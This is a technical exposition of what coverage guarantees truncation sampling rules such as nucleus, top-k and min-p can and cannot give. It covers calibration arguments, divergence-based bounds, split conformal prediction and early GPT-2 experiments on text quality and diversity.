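The proof doesn't need a true distribution with only one possible token. If the dropped token x has a true probability of .999 and the other tokens share the rest, the coverage is at most .001. Averaging over contexts doesn't help either, because the same construction works in every context where the rule drops a token. The proof applies to all the rules described so far, including min-p, eta-sampling and locally typical sampling. It also applies to nucleus sampling with p = .9999, which drops fewer tokens but still drops some.

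Nobody expects real text to behave like this, because models learn from real text, and a token with a high probability under the model usually has a fair chance of coming next. But that is an additional assumption about how P relates to P*, and setting p to .9 does not make it true. Any lower bound on coverage above zero requires such an assumption or a sample of real text.

Top-k sampling has no coverage target. If 50,000 tokens are equally likely and the model's probabilities are exactly right, k = 50 covers .1 per cent, whereas a p = .9 nucleus would keep 45,000 tokens and cover 90 per cent. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) notes more generally that sets of the k most probable labels may reach a desired coverage, but the user can't specify an error rate in advance.

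Min-p sampling and epsilon-sampling have no target either. Suppose one token has a probability of .5 and 10,000 others have .00005 each. Min-p with b = .1 keeps only the top token, and so does epsilon-sampling with a floor of .0003. Both then cover 50 per cent, even with a perfect model.

Each further cut can lower coverage but cannot raise it. Kotla and Kotla prove that the probabilities multiply. If a first cut keeps the true token with probability .95, and a later step has 90 per cent coverage in the cases where the true token survived, the two together guarantee coverage of .95 × .90 = .855.

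### What calibration would give

Calibration is one assumption that would be enough to guarantee 90 per cent coverage. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match the frequencies with which things happen, but this can mean several things when the prediction is a whole list of probabilities. The strongest version, full calibration, requires that across all contexts in which the model outputs any given distribution q, each token x comes next with frequency q(x).

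If a model is fully calibrated, nucleus coverage is at least p on average. Wherever the model outputs q, the rule picks the same set S, and the true token falls in S with a frequency equal to the sum of q(x) over S. This sum is the retained mass, which is at least p. Averaging over all the distributions the model outputs gives the result. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call this folklore and add that full calibration is often too strong a condition to hold in practice. The same reasoning works for any set that depends only on q, so a fully calibrated model gives top-k sampling an average coverage equal to its average retained mass.

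The guarantee is marginal, which means it averages over contexts. Conditional coverage, the coverage in one context, can still be close to zero. Consider a model that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token in English. It is fully calibrated, because it outputs only one distribution and tokens occur with those frequencies. Its p = .9 nucleus covers at least 90 per cent of all tokens. After "Burkina", though, the next word is nearly always "Faso", which is too rare to be in the nucleus. Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues likewise warn in *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) that a fully calibrated classifier can be far from the true distribution on individual inputs.

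Researchers usually test something weaker, called confidence calibration, which concerns only the top prediction. Among the cases where the model gives its top token a probability of .6, that token should be right 60 per cent of the time. This doesn't guarantee nucleus coverage. Suppose the model always gives four tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of .60, .30, .06 and .04, while their true probabilities are .60, 0, .20 and .20. The model is confidence-calibrated, because A is right 60 per cent of the time, but its p = .9 nucleus is A and B, which has a coverage of only .60.

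Full calibration is practically impossible to check for a language model, because a test would need many contexts in which the model outputs the same 50,000 numbers. Kazantsev and colleagues consider such tests infeasible even for ordinary classifiers with many classes. They instead define cumulative mass calibration, which requires that, at every level, the smallest set of top predictions with that much of the model's probability contains the true answer at least that often. This condition is the same as nucleus coverage, so it can't serve as independent grounds for expecting coverage. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result from a condition weaker than full calibration. Their condition amounts to requiring that the average coverage of each top set equal its average retained mass.

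Training gives some reason to expect the condition to hold roughly. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in a given respect exactly when no adjustment of a matching kind to its outputs would reduce its loss, the average of −ln P(true token) on real text. Suppose the kept tokens have .9 of the model's probability at every position, but the true token is among them only 80 per cent of the time. Lowering their share to .8 and moving the rest to the dropped tokens would reduce the loss by .044 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Training pushes a model towards such improvements.

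This argument applies to text like the training data, averaged over all of it. It holds for one kind of text, such as legal contracts, only if the model can't be improved in this way on that kind alone. Training the model afterwards to follow instructions also changes its probabilities. A later section covers the miscalibration that researchers have measured.

Applying temperature before the cut can make coverage differ from p, even for a perfect model. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 left a p = .9 nucleus with only .76 of the model's original probability. If those probabilities were exactly right, the coverage would be .76.

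### A bound from the distance to the truth

Another premise is that the model's distribution is close to the true one. The total variation distance between P* and P limits how far their probabilities can differ for any set of tokens, including the truncation set, so

coverage ≥ Z − TV(P*, P) ≥ p − TV(P*, P).

This distance is between the model and the truth, whereas the distance of 1 − Z in the previous section was between the sampler and the model. In the invented example, the distance is .17, the total by which the model understates "letter", "drawer" and "umbrella". The bound is .91 − .17 = .74, and the actual coverage is .76. The coverage is .02 higher because "letter" is inside the nucleus, so all of its true probability counts towards coverage, including the part the model leaves out.

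Nobody can measure the distance directly, because it involves the true distribution. Pinsker's inequality relates it to the loss:

TV(P*, P) ≤ √(KL(P*‖P) / 2).

A model's average loss on real text has two parts. One is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the unpredictability that remains for a perfect model. The other is the average of KL(P*‖P) over contexts, called the excess loss. Write ε for the excess loss. The average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so averaging Pinsker's inequality over contexts gives

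average coverage ≥ p − √(ε / 2).

With ε = .1 nats and p = .9, the bound is .9 − .224 = .676. An excess loss of .1 nats means a perplexity about 10.5 per cent above the lowest possible. Even for a model that good, the bound does not rule out excluding nearly a third of true tokens.

A more careful argument gives a somewhat better number. Sort tokens into two groups, kept and dropped, and compare only the groups' total probabilities. Grouping outcomes never increases a KL divergence, so the average coverage c must satisfy

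c ln(c/.9) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/.1) ≤ ε

whenever c is below .9. Solving this numerically gives the last column of the table.

| Excess loss ε, in nats per token | Average coverage at p = .9, Pinsker | Average coverage at p = .9, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| .01 | .829 | .855 |
| .05 | .742 | .793 |
| .1 | .676 | .743 |
| .5 | .400 | .505 |

Both columns require an upper limit on the excess loss.

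### Nobody knows the excess loss

A model's loss on real text is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's excess loss. Separating the two requires knowing the entropy of language, and a model's loss gives only an upper limit on that. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for the texts it analyses, so their entropy could be anywhere between zero and 2.56 nats per token.

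Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, looked for the point at which more context stops helping. They ran four models, which were either openly available or ones they had trained themselves, on 30,000 passages of web text and measured the loss per character as the context grew. The loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters. Beyond 1,000 characters, the losses of three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. The results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character of long texts falls towards zero. If the conjecture is true, nearly all the loss that remains at long range is excess. On poetry, however, the loss seemed to level off.

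Scheibner and colleagues also compared each model's loss with the average entropy of its own predictions. The two should agree if the model is very close to the true distribution, and at long contexts they agreed closely for three of the four models. Scheibner and colleagues point out that closeness to the truth isn't the only possible explanation. A model that always predicts the overall token frequencies has a loss exactly equal to the entropy of its predictions, but it is a very bad model of English.

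Comparing a model with a better one gives a lower limit on its excess loss, but a coverage guarantee needs an upper limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put the loss on the company's main test set at about .99 for GPT-3.5, about .91 for GPT-4 and about .76 for a later model. The entropy of the test text is the same for every model, so the difference between two losses equals the difference in excess loss. GPT-3.5's excess loss was therefore at least .23. If these losses are in nats per token, the best guarantee Pinsker's inequality could have given GPT-3.5 at p = .9 is .561. Its real guarantee would be lower, because the later model has some excess loss too. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time. These declines don't show how much excess loss the newest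 models still have.

The only safe upper limit on the excess loss is the whole loss. If that is 2.56 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound on coverage of .9 − 1.13, which is negative, so it guarantees no coverage.

A bound taken directly from the loss is tighter when the loss is low. At p = .9 the dropped tokens together have at most .1 of the model's probability, so each true token among them adds at least −ln .1 = 2.30 nats to the total loss. The exclusion rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 2.30. At a loss of 2.56 nats per token this bound is above 100 per cent and rules nothing out, but at .76 it would limit the exclusion rate to 33 per cent. Measuring the loss requires a sample of real text, though, and one could use that sample to count directly how many true tokens the cut excludes. Conformal prediction, the subject of the next section, builds a guarantee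 from held-out text in this way.

### What a probability threshold can guarantee

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved something about truncation that might look like a coverage guarantee. Their premise is that the model never understates the log-probability of any token by more than some number δ:

ln P*(x) − ln P(x) ≤ δ for every token x.

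Equivalently, P(x) is at least exp(−δ) times P*(x). They prove from this that every token with a model probability above 1 − exp(−δ) has a true probability greater than zero.

1. Both distributions sum to one. If the model gives token i more than its true probability, the other tokens must have correspondingly less.
2. By the premise, the model can understate another token k by at most (1 − exp(−δ)) × P*(k).
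3. Adding this up over all the other tokens gives P(i) − P*(i) ≤ (1 − exp(−δ)) × (1 − P*(i)), which is at most 1 − exp(−δ).
4. So if P(i) is greater than 1 − exp(−δ), P*(i) must be greater than zero.

With δ = .1 the threshold is .095, and after "She opened the" it keeps "door", "window", "book" and "letter". The threshold rises quickly as the model gets worse. In the invented example, the true probability of "umbrella" is 3.5 times the model's, so δ is ln 3.5 = 1.25 and the threshold is .714, which no token reaches. The theorem supports a floor of .0009, a typical setting for epsilon-sampling, only if the model never understates any token's probability by more than about .09 per cent. The theorem explains how a cut can remove impossible tokens, but the settings people use are far below the thresholds it requires for any plausible δ.

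Coverage depends on which tokens a rule drops, but the theorem is only about the tokens it keeps, so a rule can satisfy the theorem while dropping almost every token. Greedy decoding, which keeps one token, has the best chance of avoiding impossible tokens and the worst coverage of any rule that keeps the top token.

Finlayson and colleagues say that thresholds also discard tokens with a true probability above zero, and their GPT-2 examples include ordinary names. After "Taylor", nucleus sampling kept "Miller" and dropped "Wilson", the next token in the ranking, although both had a probability of about .002. After "My name is", it dropped "Curt", "Stewart", "Avery" and "Maxwell".

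They also show that one known source of error can be used to prove that a token below the threshold is possible. GPT-2 XL computes 50,257 logits from an internal vector of 1,600 numbers, so it can output only a small family of distributions. If training has found the distribution with the lowest loss in that family, the true distribution must satisfy certain linear equations involving the model's output. A token is possible if every distribution that gives it zero probability breaks one of those equations or the limit set by δ.

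In their toy case, a model gives three tokens probabilities of .33, .50 and .17, and no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's. The threshold is .474, so it keeps only the token with .50. The equations prove that the token with .17 is possible too, but they don't settle whether the token with .33 is. This extra result also assumes that the model has minimised its loss in that context, and it still concerns only which tokens are possible.

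Finlayson and colleagues' first premise does lead to a coverage bound, although they don't derive one. This is a step added here. Each dropped token's true probability is at most exp(δ) times the model's. The dropped tokens have a total probability of 1 − Z under the model, which is at most 1 − p, so their true total is at most exp(δ)(1 − p), and

coverage ≥ 1 − exp(δ)(1 − p).

This bound holds in each context where the premise holds, whereas the bounds from the excess loss hold only on average. In the invented example, the bound is 1 − 3.5 × .1 = .65 and the actual coverage is .76. The table shows how the bound and the threshold change with δ.

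| δ | Greatest ratio of true to model probability | Finlayson and colleagues' threshold | Coverage bound at p = .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | 1.11 | .095 | .889 |
| .5 | 1.65 | .393 | .835 |
| 1 | 2.72 | .632 | .728 |
| 2 | 7.39 | .865 | .261 |

At δ = 2.30 the bound reaches zero. For top-k sampling, the software can put the observed Z in place of p.

Checking δ would require the true probability of every possible next token, and a long context usually occurs only once. If "umbrella" comes next, we learn that it was possible, but its true probability could have been .04 or .9. Finlayson and colleagues add that it isn't entirely clear what the true distribution of natural language means, and they use the distribution of internet text as a stand-in. Since δ is a maximum over the whole vocabulary, it is large if even one token's probability is badly understated.

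We can bound δ from the model's output alone. No true probability is above 1, so δ is at most −ln of the smallest probability in the distribution. This limit is lowest when the distribution is flat, but even then it is 10.8 for 50,000 tokens. The corresponding threshold is .99998, and the coverage bound is far below zero.

### Whole passages

Coverage is a rate for single tokens, but a sampler can reproduce a passage only if every token in it is in the truncation set at its position. Suppose 8 per cent of the tokens people write fall outside the set (a later section gives measured rates), and that exclusions at different positions are independent. The chance that the sampler can reproduce a passage of n tokens is then .92ⁿ. That is 19 per cent for 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, and .02 per cent for 100 tokens, or about 1 passage in 4,000.

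Independence is an assumption, and real exclusions may well cluster in difficult passages. Even without independence, the union bound limits the chance of at least one exclusion to the sum of the chances at each position, so a passage of n tokens survives with probability at least 1 − .08n. That probability is also at most .92, because the passage has to survive at every position.

| Tokens in the passage | Guaranteed by the union bound | If independent | Highest possible |
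|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .92 | .92 | .92 |
| 5 | .60 | .66 | .92 |
| 12 | .04 | .37 | .92 |
| 20 | 0 | .19 | .92 |
| 100 | 0 | .0002 | .92 |

The highest value requires all the exclusions to fall in the same 8 per cent of passages. In a less extreme case, half the passages have no exclusions and the other half have a rate of 16 per cent. The overall rate is still 8 per cent, but 52 per cent of 20-token passages survive. Uneven rates within a passage reduce survival instead. If half the positions in every passage have no exclusions and the other half have a rate of 16 per cent, survival falls to 17 per cent.

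Longer text needs a stricter cut. To guarantee by the union bound that 90 per cent of 100-token passages survive, the exclusion rate must be at most .1 per cent per token. With a fully calibrated model, that means p = .999.

### When other good tokens remain

For someone who wants one readable story, losing the novelist's word "umbrella" matters little if the truncation set still contains good tokens such as "door". Every lost token counts as a failure in the exclusion rate, even when a good alternative remains, so the rate overstates the harm to any single text.

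The objection considers the chance that truncation keeps some acceptable token, rather than the writer's own token. This chance is at least as high as the coverage, because the writer's own token is always acceptable to the writer. But the impossibility proof still applies, since the model's probabilities can't rule out that all the acceptable tokens were dropped. We need experiments on generated text to find out whether truncation usually leaves good tokens.

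Some positions have only one acceptable token. In one of Finlayson and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 correctly identifies Accra as the capital of Ghana, giving the name's first token a probability of .99. If a model were equally sure of a wrong city, the p = .9 nucleus would contain only the mistake. Sampling more answers would never produce the right city, which matters to anyone who generates many answers and picks the best. A token with a probability of .04 has a 98 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws from the full distribution, but no chance once the cut has removed it.

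The losses are also systematic, because a cut removes the tokens to which the model gives low probability in every text. After "My name is", "David" is a fine substitute for "Avery" in one story, but if 10,000 stories were generated from that opening with the cut Finlayson and colleagues used, "Avery" would never be the next word.

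## How held-out text can turn a cut into a guarantee

Split conformal prediction chooses the cut using a sample of real text, which supplies the information that the model's probabilities lack. The "split" is between this sample, called the calibration set, and the data used to train the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes conformal prediction as a way to turn any model's rough measure of its own uncertainty into a rigorous one. The method adjusts only the cut and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

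### Choosing p from held-out tokens

Suppose we have n positions in text that the model did not see in training, and we know which token the writer used at each. The score of a position is the sum of the model's probabilities from its most likely token down to and including the writer's token. After "She opened the", if the writer chose "letter", the score is .32 + .20 + .14 + .10 = .76. It would be .32 for "door" and 1 for "umbrella".

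1. Choose the permitted miss rate α, for example .1 for 90 per cent coverage.
2. Compute the n scores and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Run nucleus sampling with that score as p.

For n = 1,000 and α = .1, the position is 1,001 × .9 = 900.9, rounded up to 901. If the 901st score is .963, the sampler uses p = .963. When Kotla and Kotla calibrated a model for 90 per cent coverage, the cut was .9847.

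Suppose every held-out position were like "She opened the", with the true probabilities invented in the previous section. About 760 of the 1,000 scores would be .91 or lower, and about 860 would be .96 or lower. For α = .1, the 901st score would be 1, so the sampler would have to keep all eight tokens. For α = .2, the 801st score would be .96, so the sampler would keep seven tokens, which have a total true probability of .86.

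The same steps work for top-k sampling if the score is the token's rank. If the 901st smallest rank is 62, then k is 62. The steps also work for the other rules with a single setting, provided that loosening the setting never removes a token and the loosest setting keeps the whole vocabulary.

| Rule | Score of the writer's token | Score of "letter" | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | cumulative probability down to the token | .76 | p = chosen score |
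| Top-k | rank | 4 | k = chosen score |
| Epsilon-sampling | 1 − its probability | .90 | floor of 1 − chosen score, keeping tokens exactly at the floor |
| Min-p | top token's probability divided by its own | 3.2 | b = 1 / chosen score |

The scores have to come from the distribution that the sampler will cut. If the sampler applies a temperature of 0.5 before truncation, the scores have to be computed at that temperature too. The calibrated p then makes up for the coverage that the low temperature would otherwise remove.

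### Why the 901st score works

The proof needs the 1,000 held-out positions and the new position to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probability. If we sort all 1,001 scores together and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 places. It is at or below the 901st held-out score exactly when it lands in one of the first 901 places, which has probability 901/1,001, or about .9001. Whenever that happens, the nucleus contains the true token, so the coverage is at least .9.

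The 900th score would give coverage of only 900/1,001 = .899, which is why the formula uses n + 1 and rounds up. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Nine held-out tokens are enough for α = .1, because the position is then ⌈10 × .9⌉ = 9 and the cut is the largest score. With eight or fewer, the position is beyond the end of the list, so the guarantee requires keeping every token.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so a bad model gets the same coverage guarantee, but its sets are larger. If a model ranked the vocabulary at random and gave every token about the same probability, the calibrated nucleus would have to keep about nine-tenths of the vocabulary to reach 90% coverage.

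When no scores are tied, the set of tokens with scores at or below the cut has coverage of at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or .901 here. The nucleus can exceed this because it also keeps the token that brings the total past p. Romano and colleagues remove the excess by dropping that last token at random, with probability equal to the amount by which the total exceeds p, divided by the token's own probability. After "She opened the" with p = .9, the total exceeds p by .01 and "gate" has probability .07, so they would drop "gate" one time in seven. This works for a list of possible answers, but a sampler needs at least one token to draw from, and after "The capital of France is" the same rule would drop "Paris" about 3 times in 100 and leave an empty set.

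The target miss rate, α, must be fixed before anyone looks at the data. In *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe a doctor whose 99 per cent set contains seven diagnoses and who would rather have the three in the 98 per cent set. Switching after seeing the sets undermines the guarantee, and they compare it to p-hacking, which is adjusting an analysis until it gives the wanted result. Someone who calibrates p, dislikes the text it produces and relaxes α has done the same thing. Gauthier and colleagues use a different kind of score comparison that allows α to depend on the data. The sets are usually slightly larger, and the guarantee becomes that the actual miss rate divided by the chosen α is at most 1 on average.

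### What calibration changed for image classifiers

Later papers call Romano and colleagues' method adaptive prediction sets. Without the calibration step, its set is exactly the nucleus with p = 1 − α.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, measured how far the uncalibrated version falls short. They tested nine standard classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a target coverage of 90 per cent. Each of the 100 trials used 20,000 images for calibration and 20,000 for testing. The uncalibrated sets covered between 88.5 and 89.6 per cent, while the calibrated methods all covered 90.0 or 90.1 per cent. The table shows four of the classifiers.

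| Classifier | Uncalibrated coverage | Uncalibrated set size | Calibrated nucleus size | Calibrated top-k size | Nucleus with rank penalty, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt101 | .889 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| ResNet152 | .895 | 9.78 | 10.4 | 2.63 | 2.11 |
| Inception | .885 | 75.4 | 89.1 | 6.30 | 5.32 |
| ShuffleNet | .891 | 28.9 | 31.9 | 6.46 | 5.05 |

The shortfall is small, but Angelopoulos and colleagues had first corrected each classifier's probabilities with a temperature fitted to the calibration images, which favours the uncalibrated set. They also used the randomised version that sometimes drops the last label, which a nucleus sampler doesn't do.

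For Inception, gaining 1.5 points of coverage took about 14 more labels per image, while calibrated top-k sets reached 90 per cent coverage with about six. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the large sets to the tail, where the order of the unlikely categories is mostly chance. A true label deep in the tail gets a score close to 1, which raises the cut for every image. They add a penalty to the score for each place a label ranks beyond a chosen depth, which amounts to a soft combination of the nucleus and top-k cuts.

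A fixed k probably has less of an advantage on text. ResNet152's top prediction is correct for 78 per cent of the images, so most of them have one clear answer, whereas a text often has hundreds of reasonable next tokens.

### An average over contexts and over calibration sets

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over both contexts and the calibration sets one might have drawn. A user has only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives depends on which examples happened to be drawn.

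Angelopoulos and Bates show that, if there are no ties, the coverage obtained from one calibration set of n held-out points follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For n = 1,000 and α = .1, this is Beta(901, 100), with a mean of .900 and a standard deviation of .0095, or about one percentage point. Coverage is typically between 88 and 92 per cent, and nearly half of all calibration sets give slightly less than 90 per cent. The standard deviation is about 3 points with 100 held-out tokens and about .3 points with 10,000.

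A user who wants to be confident in the coverage from their particular calibration set can use a later score in the sorted list. For n = 1,000, using roughly the 916th score makes it 95 per cent likely that the coverage is at least .9.

Average coverage can hide much lower coverage in some contexts. Angelopoulos and Bates describe two groups that make up 90 and 10 per cent of a population. If the sets always contain the right answer for the first group and never for the second, overall coverage is 90 per cent. For text, the first group might be business reports and the second poems.

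Real sets show a mild form of this. Angelopoulos and colleagues sorted the calibrated nucleus sets for ResNet152 by size. Sets with at most one label covered 88 per cent of their images, and sets with more than 100 labels covered 97 per cent. The excess coverage on hard images offset the misses on images that looked easy.

The choice of score affects how uneven the coverage is. In simulations with ten classes, Romano and colleagues measured coverage in the worst-covered slice containing at least a tenth of the data. With one probability threshold for every case, as calibrated epsilon-sampling would use, coverage there was well below 90 per cent even with the true probabilities. The cumulative score reached 90 per cent with the true probabilities and came close with probabilities learned by a classifier.

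### Why no method can cover every context

Conditional coverage would require at least 90 per cent coverage in every context. Romano and colleagues cite two proofs that this is impossible without strong assumptions, one by Vovk and one in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019).

The reasoning is similar to the previous section's argument about rules that use only the model's probabilities. Suppose a method did guarantee 90 per cent coverage in every context, whatever the true distribution. Suppose also that a 500-word context is so rare that the calibration text almost certainly doesn't contain it. If the true distribution in that context changes so that "umbrella" always comes next, the calibration data stay the same and the method still outputs the same set. To keep its guarantee, that set must contain "umbrella" about 90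 per cent of the time. The same argument applies to every other token, so on average the set must hold about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, or 45,000 tokens out of 50,000.

Barber and colleagues state the result for numerical predictions, such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure. In that setting, the interval must have infinite expected length at almost every input. Their version exempts inputs that recur with positive probability. A one-word context like "The" comes up often enough to calibrate separately, but most long contexts occur only once.

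Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker goal, 90 per cent coverage in every group of contexts that makes up at least a share δ of the whole. One way to get it is to calibrate for an overall miss rate of αδ, where α = 0.1. Even if every miss fell in one such group, the miss rate there would be at most αδ/δ = α. Protecting every group of a tenth or more this way takes 99 per cent coverage overall, which means using the 991st score out of 1,000. They prove that no method can do essentially better when the groups may be arbitrary. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists several later attempts to relax the goal further or add assumptions that make it reachable.

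Naming the groups in advance is easier. A user who cares about contracts and poems can calibrate a separate p for each, given enough held-out tokens of both kinds.

### Where the guarantee lapses

Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so consecutive tokens are not exchangeable. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger acknowledge this in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023), which applies conformal prediction to next tokens. They rely on *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022), which proves that coverage falls by at most a penalty term if the data are stationary (their statistics don't drift) and distant points are nearly independent.

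Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, prove a sharper bound that also allows predictors to use past observations, as language models do. In their simulation, the loss of coverage looked proportional to t/n, where t measures how far dependence reaches and n is the length of the calibration run. The earlier bound was of order √(t/n). If dependence reached 200 tokens and the calibration run had 10,000, t/n would be 0.02 and √(t/n) about 0.14, ignoring constants.

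Nobody knows the right t for text. Ravfogel and colleagues point to evidence that LSTMs, an older kind of network, used only about 200 words of context. But Scheibner and colleagues found that more context still improved predictions at about 10,000 characters, which suggests that the dependence extends much further. A safer approach is to take one random position from each of many separate documents, which restores exchangeability for a random position in a new document from the same source. Ravfogel and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their calibration with a single token per sentence, which is reassuring, although sentences from the same article can still be related.

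Even a valid guarantee for each token weakens as the passage gets longer. *CoVeR* (2025) gives the combined guarantee as (1 − α)^L for L tokens.

A change of domain also breaks exchangeability. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs in the same categories as ImageNet, but classifiers make more errors on them. The five labels that ResNet152 ranks highest include the right one for 94 per cent of ImageNet images but only 87.6 per cent of ImageNet-V2 images. This is the coverage of top-k with k = 5, so a cut tuned on ImageNet would miss the right label about twice as often on ImageNet-V2. When Angelopoulos and colleagues recalibrated on ImageNet-V2, coverage returned to 90 per cent and the prediction sets grew.

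*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. This method had better coverage than the standard one under domain shift on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but it still needs calibration prompts similar to the new ones. Calibration passages that were in the training data are also a problem because the model may predict them unusually well, which makes the scores too low and the cut too tight.

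Free generation is the most serious case, since it is what people use top-k and nucleus sampling for. If a person writes a prompt and the model continues it, the guarantee can apply to the first new token. After that, the context includes the model's own words, and no person has continued it, so there is no true next token to cover. The held-out text contains no such contexts either. Covering what a person would have written next would require a calibration set in which people continue the model's texts.

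### From tokens to whole answers

A finished answer can be judged even when no single token has a true value. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, use this to move the guarantee from tokens to sets of answers. Their method takes a prompt and samples answers one at a time:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score, such as the model's probability for it adjusted for length, is below a threshold, or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise add it.
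3. Stop when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a third threshold, or when the number of samples reaches a maximum. If neither has happened, go back to step 1.

An admission function decides which answers count as acceptable, for instance by checking them against an expert's reference. The method uses calibration prompts to choose the three thresholds together, so it needs a different procedure from sorting scores. For each combination of thresholds, it counts the calibration prompts for which the set contains no acceptable answer, then tests whether the true failure rate could exceed the permitted rate ε.

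Suppose the permitted failure rate ε is .2 and a combination of settings fails on 13 of 100 prompts. If its true failure rate were .2, 13 or fewer failures would occur with probability .047. This is below δ = .05, the permitted chance of accepting a bad combination, so the combination would pass. Testing many combinations requires a correction to keep the chance of accepting any bad one below δ. Among those that pass, the method picks the one that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

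The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration prompts, the chance that a new prompt's set contains an acceptable answer is at least 1 − ε. This is stronger than the ordinary conformal guarantee in one respect, because δ limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set. It is still an average over prompts, so it may not hold for a particular type of prompt.

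The guarantee also requires the prompts to be independent draws from one distribution. Quach and colleagues say that this rules out conversations, where each prompt depends on the previous ones, and any change in that distribution between calibration and use. The admission function must approximate real quality well, although the guarantee still holds if the function is too strict.

They tested the method on radiology reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with at most 20 samples per prompt and δ = .05. Over 100 trials, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, the model was LLaMA-13B and an answer had to match a reference exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation. Averaged over the range of targets, the versions that judged a set by its answers' probabilities produced sets less than half the size of those from a baseline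 that kept a calibrated number of samples.

The maximum number of samples limits what the method can guarantee. If each sample independently has a 20 per cent chance of being acceptable, it takes 11 samples to bring the chance of having no acceptable sample below 10 per cent. Twenty samples can reach that level only if each has at least an 11 per cent chance of being acceptable.

Quach and colleagues sampled radiology reports with k = 50 and p = 1, the defaults of the software library they used. If a cut like this removes a token that every acceptable answer needs, further samples can't help, and the prompt counts as a failure during calibration. When too many prompts fail, no combination of thresholds passes the test, and the method returns no setting.

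## Experiments on text quality and diversity

Top-k and nucleus sampling became standard because readers preferred the text they produced, although neither guarantees coverage. To compare sampling rules, researchers generate text with each one, then score it automatically or show it to human raters. Early experiments used GPT-2 and showed large differences between the rules, but later researchers traced most of those differences to the chosen settings. On recent models at temperature 1, they usually find little difference even between truncation and plain sampling.

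### The GPT-2 comparison of 2019

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of held-out web documents, each up to 40 tokens long. They generated 5,000 passages for each decoding method, stopping each passage at an end-of-document token or at 200 tokens.

| Text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Repetition, per cent | Combined human and statistical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | .31 | .28 | – |
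| Plain sampling | 22.73 | .28 | .22 | .67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | .39 | .78 | .19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | .32 | .28 | .94 |
| Nucleus, p = .95 | 13.13 | .32 | .36 | .97 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log P(token), computed here with GPT-2, which also wrote the generated text. The human text's perplexity of 12.38 corresponds to choosing among about 12 equally likely tokens at every step. Generated text should match this value rather than minimize it, because the most predictable text is repetitive. Greedy decoding had a perplexity of 1.50, and 74 per cent of its passages ended in a loop. A perfect model would have the same perplexity on its own samples as on human text, but GPT-2's was almost twice as high under plain sampling. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to unlikely tokens, which create contexts where the model predicts badly and so lead to more unlikely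 tokens.

BLEU scores a text by how many short word sequences it shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the other passages from the same sampler as references, so a high score means the passages resemble one another. Repetition is the percentage of passages that end in a loop, defined as a phrase of at least two tokens that occurs three or more times.

To compute HUSE, the combined score, 20 crowdworkers rated how typical each of 200 passages per method seemed. Holtzman and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to separate human from generated passages using only two numbers per passage, the human rating and the probability under the sampler. The score rises as the classifier makes more mistakes, and a score of 1 means the classifier does no better than guessing.

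Top-k and nucleus sampling both scored close to zero at first, although people favoured their text, because the samplers did not cover all human text. A human passage with even one token that truncation removes has probability zero under the sampler, while every generated passage has a positive probability, so the classifier could tell human and generated passages apart without the ratings. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10 per cent of the model's full distribution back in when they generated text for this score.

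With p = .95, the excluded tokens have at most .05 of the model's probability, so the mixture draws one of them at most 5 times per 1,000 tokens on average. This changes the text only slightly, but the .97 is for a sampler that can produce any token in the vocabulary. The .19 and .94 for top-k sampling come from mixtures of the same kind.

Holtzman and colleagues concluded that nucleus sampling was the best method available. In the table, it clearly beats k = 40, but k = 640 comes within .03 of it on the combined score, and they give no margins of error. They objected to a large k because the probability of the resulting texts varied widely, which they took as a sign of incoherence.

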